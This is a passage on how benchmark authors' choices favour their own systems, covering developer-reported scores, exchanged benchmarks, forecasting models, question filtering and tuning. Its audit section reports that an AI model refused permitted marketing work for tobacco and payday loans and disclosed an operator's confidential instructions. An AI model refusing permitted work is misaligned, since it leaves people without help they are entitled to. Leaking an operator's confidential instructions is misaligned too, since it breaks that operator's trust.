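Reported gains on CHB-MIT, a collection of brain recordings from children with epilepsy, also disappeared once the competing systems had comparable components (*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, 2026).

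### When developers' own scores hold up

Epoch AI checked whether the scores that AI companies publish for their own models are inflated, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It compared the published scores with results from its own runs for eight leading models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score, % | Epoch AI's score, % | Difference | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
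|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the eight models rank in the same order in both columns. Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported are higher than Epoch AI's.

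The check could easily have missed modest inflation. With standard errors of this size, a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the test to flag it, while the published scores of the top three models are less than 2 points apart. Pooling the seven self-reported scores gives a slightly more precise estimate. They exceed Epoch AI's by 1.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 3.1, which is consistent with no inflation or with an average inflation of 3 points.

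The standard errors are close to what we would expect from chance in which 198 questions the test includes. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that chance affects both scores alike. If developers published their models' answers, comparing them with Epoch AI's question by question would remove this source of error and make smaller differences detectable.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier benchmarks to run. The evaluator sends a question with four possible answers and reads off a letter. Even so, Epoch AI staff reported in a newsletter post that when they varied the prompt and the randomness of one model's answers, its average score ranged from 74 to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real programs, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model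 its tools. Changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Agreement on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence of how well developers' scores would hold up on benchmarks that use a scaffold.

Technical faults can also lower the score a model gets from a neutral evaluator. The same post describes outside companies that host a model but cut its answers short or return nothing, and an evaluator who counts these as wrong will underrate the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-percentage-point difference on one benchmark between its own way of connecting to its model and the standard one.

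Epoch AI's result is compatible with the failed claims in other fields because Epoch AI checked the scores developers published for their own models, while the re-tests of recommenders checked whether a new model beat its rivals. Even in those re-tests, the authors' own scores were often reproducible. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced CMN's results on all three of its data sets, but CMN lost first place because the older methods scored higher once somebody tuned them. In the invented example of the office-document programs, Alder's 7 out of 10 was also a correct count, in the same round in which Birch fell behind because it lacked its old settings.

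*The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight large language models, which anyone can download. In 22 of the reports, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents, sometimes because they could not run the other model. A copied score may come from a different prompt or scaffold, so the reader cannot tell how much of the gap in scores comes from the models themselves.

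Only eight of the 40 reports include any third-party evaluation. In eight of the 40, the developers reran all the models they compared under one set-up, as Mistral did for Mistral 7B. Readers of that report know where every number came from, but Mistral still chose the set-up.

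## Measuring the advantage by exchanging benchmarks

Neutral comparisons are scarce, but benchmarks from two companies can sometimes substitute for one. If each company's system has a score on both benchmarks, we can compare how the systems score on their own company's benchmark with how they score on the other company's. The gap between these scores in this crossed design gives an estimate of the author advantage.

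Suppose the makers of Birch respond to Alder's announcement with their own benchmark for office documents, and both programs are run on both benchmarks. The scores on Alder's benchmark are the final ones from the invented example, and those on Birch's are also invented.

| Score, % | Alder's benchmark | Birch's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 92 | 62 |
| Birch | 50 | 80 |

Each company can now advertise a win. To get anything more useful out of the table, we need a model of where the scores come from. The simplest one is a sum:

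score = system's ability + benchmark's difficulty + h, if the system's maker wrote the benchmark

"Difficulty" here means the number of points that a benchmark adds to or takes from everybody's score, and h is the home advantage. Write a₁ and a₂ for the abilities of Alder and Birch, and d₁ and d₂ for the difficulties of their makers' benchmarks. The four scores are then:

| | Alder's benchmark | Birch's benchmark |
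|---|---|---|
| Alder | a₁ + d₁ + h | a₁ + d₂ |
| Birch | a₂ + d₁ | a₂ + d₂ + h |

The two home scores add up to a₁ + a₂ + d₁ + d₂ + 2h. The two away scores add up to the same thing without the 2h. Subtracting one sum from the other therefore removes both abilities and both difficulties:

h = (home sum − away sum) / 2

For Alder and Birch, that is (172 − 112) / 2, or 30 points. Each program has had one home test and one away test, so under the model their difference in ability is the difference between their averages, which are 77 for Alder and 65 for Birch. Alder is better by 12 points. Home advantage raises that lead to 42 points on Alder's own benchmark and puts Alder 18 points behind on Birch's.

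When lower scores are better, as with error rates, a home advantage makes the home sum smaller, so h is the away sum minus the home sum, divided by two.

Authors may win because they build better systems, which the counts of wins could not rule out. Exchanging benchmarks accounts for this, because a better system is better on both benchmarks and its ability cancels out.

This method assumes that the model is correct, which can't be checked with only two benchmarks. The model has four unknowns (the general level of the scores, the gap in ability, the gap in difficulty, and h) and there are only four scores, so it fits any table perfectly, even when it is wrong. It also assumes that both companies have the same home advantage. If they don't, the formula gives the average of the two.

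Including more companies helps. If every system is run on every benchmark, h is the average home score minus the average away score. Three companies provide nine scores for six unknowns, so the extra scores allow a limited check of whether the model is wrong.

### Two companies' rules for their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its AI models to behave. A 2026 audit turned both documents into tests and ran a model from each company on both sets of tests.

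The researcher who led the audit broke the constitution into 205 testable rules on subjects such as honesty and avoiding harm, and did much the same with the Model Spec. For each rule, an auditor model, using a tool called Petri, made up a situation and tried to get the tested model to break the rule. A conversation could run to 30 turns and include tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A model judge scored every conversation on 38 scales. Anthropic's Claude models then reviewed the suspicious conversations and decided which contained a real violation.

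| Violation rate, % | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 15.0 | 2.5 |

The away rates add up to 20.6 and the home rates to 4.5, so h is (20.6 − 4.5) / 2, or about 8 percentage points. That exceeds both home rates and Sonnet 4.6's away rate.

The rates are based on small counts. GPT-5.2 violated the constitution 31 times in about 200 test cases, Sonnet 4.6 violated the Model Spec 11 times, and the two models violated their own developers' documents only five and four times. If the test cases were independent, a 95% interval for h would run from roughly 5 to 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the advantage, but the second digit of any estimate means little.

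Percentage points are also an awkward unit here. If a home advantage lowered every violation rate by 8 percentage points, Sonnet 4.6's rate on the Model Spec would be about −2% had Anthropic written it, which is impossible. Ratios avoid this problem. The product of the away rates is 16.8 times the product of the home rates, and the square root of 16.8 is 4.1. By this measure, once ability and difficulty have cancelled, a model breaks the other company's rules about four times as often as its own company's.

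The researcher noted that GPT-5.2's violation rate rises sixfold on the other company's document, while Sonnet 4.6's rises only threefold. The constitution may be the harder test, so this doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's model has the larger home advantage. The audit's results for Gemini 3 Pro can help to settle this, because Google, which developed it, wrote neither document. Gemini's violation rate was 6.1% on the Model Spec and above 12% on the constitution, a difference of about 6 points or more.

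If Gemini's difference reflects difficulty alone, then at least 6 of the 12.5 points that GPT-5.2 loses on the constitution are due to difficulty, and at most 6.6 are home advantage. Sonnet 4.6 scores 3.6 points lower on the Model Spec even though the Model Spec is easier by at least 6 points, so its home advantage is at least 9.5 points. Sonnet 4.6 therefore has the larger home advantage, which reverses the apparent order of the two companies. One outsider is weak evidence for this, since Gemini may behave in ways that suit the Model Spec, but the reversal shows that adding a single neutral model to a crossed design can change the conclusion.

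### What cancels and what doesn't

The audit's most obvious flaw is that, to save money, the researcher used a cheaper auditor model for the Model Spec (Claude Sonnet 4.5) than for the constitution (Claude Opus 4.5). This does less damage than one would expect. A more persistent auditor should catch more violations, but if it catches more from both tested models, it only makes one document look harder, and exchanging benchmarks cancels out differences in difficulty between the documents.

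Using Claude as the reviewer is similar up to a point. A reviewer that is lenient toward Claude models in general will make Sonnet 4.6 look better on both documents, which the formula treats as ability. A bias that affects only one pairing of model and document is a problem, however. Where the constitution is vague, a Claude reviewer may read it as Sonnet 4.6 does and forgive conduct that a human reader or a GPT reviewer would count as a violation. That would lower Sonnet 4.6's violation rate only on the constitution and raise h by half that amount. Repeating the review with models from other companies would test this, since the same arithmetic works for crossed judges.

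Some of the gap also comes from disagreement between the documents. Sonnet 4.6 told a user about confidential instructions from the business that had deployed it. The Model Spec prohibits this, but the researcher reads the constitution as favouring it, so no model could satisfy both. Sonnet 4.6 also refused to help market tobacco and payday loans. Under the Model Spec, it should have helped without moralising.

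The researcher attributes three of Sonnet 4.6's 11 violations to disagreements of this kind and gives an adjusted rate of 3.0% without them. That figure seems to be a mistake, because 11 violations at a rate of 5.58% imply 197 test cases, and eight violations in 197 are 4.1%. The corrected rate lowers h to 7.3 points, and the published 3.0% lowers it to 6.8. Neither value of h is quite fair, because nobody removed such disagreements from GPT-5.2's 31 violations of the constitution.

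The write-up has other inconsistencies. GPT-5.2's rate on the Model Spec is 1.5% in one passage and 2.5% in others. The stated rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is 3.9%, but the list below it contains 15 violations, which would make the rate 7.3%. The write-up also says in one place that the same model judged both documents and in another that the judge changed along with the auditor.

These slips matter a good deal to anyone quoting a single rate, but less for h, because GPT-5.2's large away rate dominates the sum. Replacing 2.5% with 1.5% raises h from 8.1 to 8.6 points. The choice of settings could matter more. GPT-5.2's rate on its own company's document ranged from 2.5 to 7.1% depending on the variant and how much reasoning it did, so a crossed comparison needs the same variant in both columns.

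### Three companies that forecast

Forecasting is a less lopsided case. Three companies each publish a benchmark and make a family of pretrained forecasting models, which learn from a large collection of past measurements and then forecast new series, such as a shop's sales or the load on a server. Salesforce has the benchmark GIFT-Eval and the model family Moirai, Amazon has fev-bench and Chronos, and Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has BOOM and Toto.

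The launch results come from *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) and *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). The table gives each family's rank among the pretrained families in each benchmark's launch paper, counting only the best size of each model.

| Benchmark at launch | Moirai (Salesforce) | Toto (Datadog) | Chronos (Amazon) |
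|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval (Salesforce), 2024 | 1st of 4 | not entered | 2nd of 4 |
| BOOM (Datadog), 2025 | 2nd of 7 | 1st of 7 | 4th of 7 |
| fev-bench (Amazon), 2025 | level 4th of 7 | 3rd of 7 | level 4th of 7 |

Salesforce's Moirai and Datadog's Toto achieved their best rankings on their own developers' benchmarks. Amazon's Chronos did not. When Amazon's researchers launched their benchmark, Chronos ranked behind Toto and level with Moirai, and it came sixth on a second measure, the average reduction in error. Salesforce's win on its own benchmark also needs qualifying, because PatchTST, which trains separately on each data set, ranked above Moirai overall.

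However, rankings are a poor basis for calculating h, because they depend on which other models entered, and the field improved between 2024 and 2025. Moirai's fall from first to fourth could be due to the loss of home advantage or to the arrival of TiRex and a new version of TimesFM, which took the top two places on fev-bench. A new version of Moirai had also come out by then.

Scores are better, and the launch papers report enough of them to compare two pairs of models. On all three benchmarks, a model's error can be expressed as a percentage of the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last season's values. Lower percentages mean more accurate forecasts. Cohen and colleagues report these percentages for Toto and Moirai on both BOOM and GIFT-Eval. For Toto and Chronos-Bolt, a faster version of Chronos, the errors come from their developers' benchmarks, BOOM and fev-bench.

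| Pair | Home errors | Away errors | h, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto and Moirai | 37.5 + 50.6 = 88.1 | 43.7 + 42.8 = 86.5 | −0.8 |
| Toto and Chronos-Bolt | 37.5 + 61.1 = 98.6 | 59.3 + 45.1 = 104.4 | +2.9 |

The comparison between Toto and Moirai shows no home advantage. Toto's error is 12% lower than Moirai's on Datadog's benchmark, BOOM, and 14% lower on Salesforce's. It would therefore have been wrong to discount Toto's lead over Moirai on BOOM because Datadog made both Toto and the benchmark, though a reader who saw only that result might reasonably have done so.

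The comparison between Toto and Chronos-Bolt shows some advantage for a model on its own benchmark. Toto leads by 7.6 points on BOOM, its own benchmark, and by 1.8 on fev-bench, Chronos-Bolt's. As a ratio, errors are about 8% higher on the other model's benchmark than on a model's own, which is small compared with the fourfold ratio for the behaviour documents.

Both estimates are imperfect because BOOM and fev-bench measure probabilistic error in slightly different ways. Also, if a model has trained on data used in a fev-bench task, Amazon replaces its result on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. Amazon did this for 8% of Toto's tasks. This is a sensible penalty for leaked data, but it moves a competitor's score closer to that of Amazon's own model. For Moirai 2.0 the share was 28%, which is too high for a useful comparison with Chronos-Bolt.

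### When away is no longer away

The comparison between Toto and Moirai may show no advantage for benchmark authors partly because Salesforce helped rivals prepare for its benchmark. Aksu and colleagues published GIFT-Eval with a large training set that does not overlap with the test data, and Datadog trained Toto partly on that set. Rivals can prepare for an open benchmark almost as well as its author can, and they have more time to do so after the launch than before it.

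Later results point the same way. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) reports that Salesforce's newer model ranked fifth on one measure and sixth on another among pretrained models compared on GIFT-Eval, Salesforce's own benchmark. Datadog went further with its next model. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) chose their settings by how well a small trial model did on GIFT-Eval's validation data, which the benchmark sets aside for tuning. Two of GIFT-Eval's creators, Gerald Woo and Chenghao Liu, are now at Datadog and helped build Toto 2.0. The table of who wrote what would still list GIFT-Eval as an away benchmark for Datadog, but treating it as one would underestimate h.

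Toto 2.0 shows Datadog's home advantage more clearly because it comes in five sizes. All five beat every other company's pretrained model on BOOM, but only the three largest do so on GIFT-Eval and on TIME, a benchmark that none of the three companies made.

The second-smallest Toto 2.0 model is the clearest example. On Datadog's BOOM, its average rank is 5.53, ahead of 7.39 for Amazon's Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval, where ranks are higher because more models are compared, it averages 26.8, behind Chronos-2's 23.5. A difference in general ability cannot explain this reversal. The largest Toto 2.0 model leads on all three benchmarks, so Datadog has a strong model as well as a home advantage.

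### Specialisation and tilt look the same

BOOM consists of measurements from Datadog's own computer systems, such as memory use and failed requests. Datadog's systems also supplied 43% of the data used to train the first Toto. To keep the two apart, Datadog took this training data from systems in live use and the test data from a separate staging environment, where engineers try out software. Toto was therefore not trained on the test data, but much of its training data was similar.

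That may be what a customer wants. Datadog built Toto to forecast this kind of measurement, and if Toto does so better than a general model, BOOM should show it. But Toto may instead have learned patterns specific to Datadog's systems, in which case its lead would shrink at a company with different software. Or some detail of the test may favour Toto. The value of h is the same in all three cases.

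Familiarity with the type of data can produce such a pattern even when no competitor wrote the test. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested forecasting models only on measurements from 2026, after every model had been released, so none could have memorised the answers. TimesFM, a Google model, had trained mostly on counts of visits to Wikipedia pages. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on new Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places ahead on weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates.

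If Google had published a benchmark of Wikipedia visits, people would have called that difference a home advantage. TimesFM really is better at forecasting Wikipedia visits, but that is no reason to choose it for forecasting electricity use.

Systems' relative performance sometimes shifts between benchmarks with no known connection to authorship. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods for forecasting customer spending at their employer, a marketplace for technicians. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 came fourth and Amazon's Chronos-2 eighth. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, Chronos-2 ranked ahead of Moirai 2.0 on four of the seven groups of data, behind it on two and tied with it on one. The additive model can't account for such shifts because it gives each system one ability that applies everywhere. This variation could easily produce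 an h of about one point, like the −0.8 for Toto and Moirai.

The scoring rule can change a system's rank much more. The employer's forecasting method ranked second of 19 when Islam and Mohammed scored forecasts of total spending, and 23rd of 25 when they scored forecasts for individual customers. A value of h is therefore specific to the scoring rule as well as to the pair of benchmarks.

Distinguishing specialisation from tilt requires a third benchmark for the same task, built by someone else. For Toto, that would be monitoring data from a company other than Datadog. If Toto kept most of its BOOM lead there, the lead would reflect real skill with a limited range. Some indirect evidence supports that reading. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, Toner and colleagues tested pretrained models on data from cloud computing systems in 2025 and found that a naive seasonal forecast beat them all.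 General models therefore seem to struggle with this kind of data outside Datadog's benchmark too, but the finding doesn't show how well Toto handles it.

Specialisation is the purpose of the behaviour documents. Anthropic wants its models to follow its constitution, and would be alarmed if they followed OpenAI's Model Spec just as well where the two conflict. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, broke the constitution in 15.0% of test cases, the same rate as GPT-5.2, so being made by Anthropic isn't enough to give a model an advantage. Anthropic's later improvement could come from training on the document, better training in general, or both. An h of 8 points is misleading only when someone presents a low violation rate on a company's own document as evidence that its model behaves better than other companies' models.

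## Checking the choice of tasks and data

Most benchmarks have no counterpart to exchange with, so readers have to look for an author advantage in the benchmark itself. The choice of tasks is a good place to start, because authors can gain from it even if they report every score correctly.

Suppose Alder's engineer spends a year collecting 40 invoices that Alder misread. She fixes the causes of 36 of these errors, then publishes all 40 invoices as a benchmark. Alder scores 90%. Birch, whose makers have never seen these invoices, reads 28 of them correctly and scores 70%. Both scores are accurate and the invoices came from real customers, but the benchmark consists of problems that Alder's makers have already worked on. A benchmark built the same way from Birch's past errors would probably favour Birch.

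Authors also tend to use data from settings they know, often because that is the data they have. Datadog, for example, built BOOM from measurements of its own systems. Authors sometimes add or remove tasks after seeing the scores, as the engineer did when she replaced a contract with an invoice in her ten-task benchmark.

### One comparison, 288 rankings

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a ranking can change while the methods stay the same. The study reanalyzed the results of an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients will survive, varying four design and analysis choices.

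The team compared the methods on all 18 data sets and on eight subsets of about half of them, such as only those with many patients or only those with few. They used two metrics, one for the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and one for how well a method ranks patients by risk. Methods sometimes crash and leave gaps in the results, which the team filled in four ways. They used four summaries of the results across data sets, including the mean, the median and the number of wins. That makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 288, combinations, and a researcher could defend any of them.

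Eight of the 13 methods came first under at least one combination, and four others reached second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, reached third at best, even though it uses no information about the individual patient. Ten of the 13 methods also finished last or tied for last under some combination.

No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so the team also simulated someone who starts from the original study's choices, goes through the four decisions one at a time, and keeps whichever option most helps a favourite method. This brought 11 of the 13 methods within one place of their best available rank. Eleven methods, not quite the same ones, needed no more than two changes.

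The choice of metric and data sets changed the rankings most, and the treatment of missing results usually changed them least. When the team drew random subsets of the 18 data sets, the rankings varied more with smaller subsets. A ranking based on three or four data sets is therefore much less reliable than one based on 18, even if the author picked the data sets blindly.

Ranks exaggerate the problem because many of the 13 methods perform about equally well, and Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from this one example. Some methods' ranks were also harder to change than others. One method that uses only clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations.

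### Two papers exchange their designs

The 288 rankings show what an author could do. In the later cross-design experiment that included NEMO, Nießl and colleagues studied designs that authors had actually used. They tested two pairs of methods: PINSPlus and NEMO, which sort cancer patients into subtypes, and SFMEB and MBCdeg, which look for genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The team reran each method on the design from the other paper in its pair, swapping the data sets and the rival methods. They also swapped the measures of success for the first pair, while the second pair already shared one.

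| Method | On its own authors' design | On the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly best of 4 | Among the worst 3 of 8 on one survival measure |
| NEMO | Best overall, less clearly | Still ahead of its rivals |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good, except in some settings where many genes differ | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse, and the data sets had more to do with it than the rivals or the measures did.

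The PINSPlus team tested its method on 34 types of cancer, and the NEMO team used ten of the same types from the same public archive. PINSPlus found significant differences in survival on nine of those ten in its own team's versions of the data, but did badly on the NEMO team's versions. The two teams had cleaned the data differently. For example, one version of the lung cancer data had 110 patients, and the other had 341. A reader who checks only the names of the data sets would wrongly conclude that both teams had used the same data.

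Nießl and colleagues say that their result, which rests on four methods, does not generalise. They tried each method on only one new design and had less expertise in running it than its authors. They could only use papers with working public code, which ruled out most candidates. All four methods also started at or near the top of their own comparisons, so a change of design had far more room to lower their ranks than to raise them. Some decline would be likely even if no author had favoured their own method.

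Some details of the original papers also count against deliberate bias. The MBCdeg paper used test data generated with software made for a rival method, TCC, in conditions that should have suited TCC. The SFMEB paper miscalculated accuracy in a way that raised some rivals' scores, and SFMEB's lead grew when Nießl and colleagues corrected the error.

### A breakthrough in 22 patients

In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) tested a promising idea for predicting a patient's disease from gene activity by telling the program which genes are known to work together. This did not improve predictions, and they then deliberately looked for a data set that would make it seem as if it did.

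They had four data sets, 12 ways of selecting which genes to use, and 11 versions of the method. For each data set they chose the gene selection that suited the basic method best, and then the best of the 11 versions. They compared the result with existing methods, including a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification program. The new method's error rate was lower than the SVM's by 2.9 percentage points on one leukaemia data set, 2.2 points on prostate cancer, and 26.9 points on a second leukaemia data set (CLL). On breast cancer it was 0.1 points higher.

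The 26.9 points on CLL amount to about six of its 22 patients, but the result would look like a breakthrough if it were published alone. Jelizarow and colleagues think the small size explains the result, because error rates from so few patients vary a lot and the best of many unstable results is usually a lucky one.

The lead on CLL mostly disappears on other patients, so it helps no one, unlike Alder's lead on the invoices it had been repaired for.

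### Questions that a model has already failed

Benchmark authors often want hard questions, and a quick way to find them is to keep only those that an existing model gets wrong. This puts that model at a disadvantage. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated, then keeping only the 40 questions that the first model failed gives it a score of zero, while the second still gets about 24 right. In practice the gap is smaller, because some questions are hard for every model and a model may answer the same question differently when tested again.

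Alder's 40 invoices came from the same kind of filter. If the engineer had tested Alder before repairing it, it would have scored close to zero instead of 90%. Choosing tasks that a system failed therefore hurts the version that failed and helps the repaired version, so the reader needs to know which version the author entered.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes this filtering for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from the weaker GPT-3.5.

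OpenAI had filtered the questions against its own models, and one of its models still came first. On a score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted, o1-preview got 44.8, GPT-4o 38.4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0. Wei and colleagues treat Claude's low score as a sanity check, since questions that were hard only for GPT-4o would have been easy for Claude. That is a fair argument that the test is hard in general, but measuring how much the filtering handicapped OpenAI's models would require scores on unfiltered questions.

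A Google team (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later filtered SimpleQA again to make *SimpleQA Verified*, cutting it to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions with doubtful answers. When several questions shared a source page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. They applied similar difficulty filters at later stages, and finally dropped 73 questions that the leading models all got right. The table shows how some models' scores changed.

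| Model | Link to the filter | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used as a filter | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Later model from a filter's family | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Later model from a filter's family | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Later model from a filter's family | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later model from a filter's family | 55.1 | 55.6 |
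| DeepSeek R1 | None | 31.9 | 33.3 |

The first three falls are statistically significant and consistent with a filter penalising the models in it and their relatives. Google's models did not follow this pattern, although the filter also included a Google model. Gemini 2.5 may have less in common with Gemini 2.0 Flash than the newer Claude models have with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cleaning also changed the mix of topics and corrected some answers, so the filter may not have caused every change.

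Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both versions. Its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 to 3.3 points, while its lead over Claude Opus 4 grew from 22.8 to 27.3. The new selection therefore did not cause Google's win, although it made Claude Opus 4 look weaker.

The choice of filter can also change how models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that rankings were generally inconsistent when researchers filtered test sets with different models. A filtered set could be unfairly hard for systems built on the same underlying model as the filter. The researchers also suggest that rankings may be unstable because a strong filter leaves so many hard questions that the models are largely guessing. Under either explanation, a company that filtered only against a competitor's model could gain an advantage, and it could reasonably justify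 the filtering by saying that the benchmark needed to be difficult.

Filtering also affects what a low score means. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by subject experts and organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The organisers tested each question on leading models before submission and rejected it if the models could answer it. The paper cites low scores as evidence of a large gap between AI and human experts. But a low score for a model used to select the questions is largely a product of the selection, so the scores of later models are better evidence of that gap.

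### What a reader can check

A reader can first check who supplied the tasks. When outside contributors supply them, as in Humanity's Last Exam, the tasks are less likely to match problems that one developer has already solved, but the organisers still choose the filter and decide which questions to accept. If the tasks come from the benchmark author's own customers or systems, the result may hold for similar customers but not elsewhere.

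Nießl and colleagues point out that readers of a benchmark study cannot tell whether its authors made their choices before or after seeing the results. A dated public plan would settle this, as would using tasks from an earlier benchmark by someone else. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (Boulesteix, 2015) advises authors to write down criteria for including data sets, such as a minimum size or particular diseases, and report the results for every data set that meets them. The criteria should reflect the work the method is for. If most real data sets in a field are small, a test on large ones can mislead even when the author follows the criteria exactly.

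Readers should also look for a list of what the author excluded and why. Haas and colleagues provide a good one, with the number of questions left after each stage. One stage removed 809 questions because their source pages belonged to web publishers that restrict how AI companies use their content. The list also gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage, which changed only from 54.4 to 55.0 after that removal. Including a competitor's scores would make the list more useful, since a stage can leave the score of the author's model unchanged and still lower a competitor's. Van Mechelen and colleagues go further and recommend that authors include cases where their new method fails, because these show what it is suitable for.

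If the author publishes separate results for each data set, readers can test the ranking themselves by leaving out one data set at a time and recalculating the averages. The table below does this for the version of the gene method that Jelizarow and colleagues chose for CLL. They also ran that version on the other three data sets. (The SVM's error rates follow from the differences that they published.)

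| Data sets included | New method's mean error, % | SVM's mean error, % | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 17.8 | 22.3 | New method |
| Without the first leukaemia set (72 patients) | 21.1 | 28.0 | New method |
| Without CLL (22 patients) | 19.4 | 16.5 | SVM |
| Without breast cancer (286 patients) | 11.6 | 18.4 | New method |
| Without prostate cancer (102 patients) | 19.0 | 26.4 | New method |

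Across all four data sets, the new method appears to reduce errors by 4.5 points. Without CLL, the smallest data set (22 patients), it makes 2.9 points more errors than the SVM. The SVM is better on each of the other three data sets, so the author's claim depends on CLL.

A ranking can hold up when any one data set is removed and still be wrong. When Jelizarow and colleagues picked a different version of their method for each data set, it beat the SVM by an average of 8.0 points. Removing CLL reduces the lead to 1.7 points, but the new method stays ahead whichever data set is removed, because each version was chosen to do well on the data set it was tested on. This check also can't account for data sets that the author tried but never published.

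## Checking the tuning and the competing systems

Even on fair tasks, Birch will do badly if nobody sets it up properly. Suppose an outside organisation writes 200 document questions, so Alder's engineer has no influence over them. She still runs Alder every night for three months, repairs it when it crashes and keeps each change that raises the score. She runs Birch once, on its default settings, in the week before publication.

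Birch's score will be lower than it could be, because nobody looked for its best settings. Some of the engineer's changes do improve Alder, but others raise its score on these 200 questions only by chance, so Alder would score lower on new ones.

Both errors are familiar in computer security. In *Benchmarking Crimes*, van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) list 22 faults in evaluations, including unfair treatment of competitors and tuning on the test data. Two readers independently checked 50 papers from leading conferences for them. The papers averaged five faults each, and only one paper had none. That average includes lesser faults such as missing version numbers, so it doesn't show how often authors treated competitors unfairly. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating.

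### The best of many tries

The audit of the SMOTE literature, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, also covers how researchers chose the settings in 71 studies.

| How the researchers chose settings | Studies |
|---|---|
| By looking at results on the evaluation data | 35 |
| Fixed or default settings for every method | 20 |
| Within the training data, or on separate data sets | 9 |
| Not stated | 7 |

In the 35 studies, the researchers chose the new method's configuration, or how much artificial data to add, by checking what scored best on the same data they used for the published comparison. The share of studies that did this rose from 36% before 2010 (about 5 of 14) to 54% since 2021 (about 13 of 24). With so few studies, the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the practice is becoming less common.

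Researchers may also try many more configurations of their own method than of its competitors. Geometric SMOTE's developers selected their method's configuration from 294 options and plain SMOTE's from two.

To see how much such a search can add to the reported score, suppose that a system has m equally good configurations. Each one's score is the same true value plus independent random noise with standard deviation s, and the author reports the highest score.

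With two configurations, the higher score is the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The gap is the difference between two independent errors, so its standard deviation is s√2. If the errors are normally distributed, the average size of the gap is √(2/π) times that, or 1.13s, and half of it is 0.56s. An author who runs the system twice and reports the better result therefore gains 0.56 standard deviations on average.

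For larger m, the expected gain is s × c(m), where

c(m) = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. The expression after x is the density of the highest score, since any one of the m configurations can score x while the other m − 1 score below it. The integral has no simple solution for large m, but a computer can evaluate it.

The table applies this to a test of 200 questions. If each configuration has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, s is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points.

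| Configurations tried | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain in points, independent noise | Gain in points, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 294 | 2.87 | 9.3 | 2.9 |

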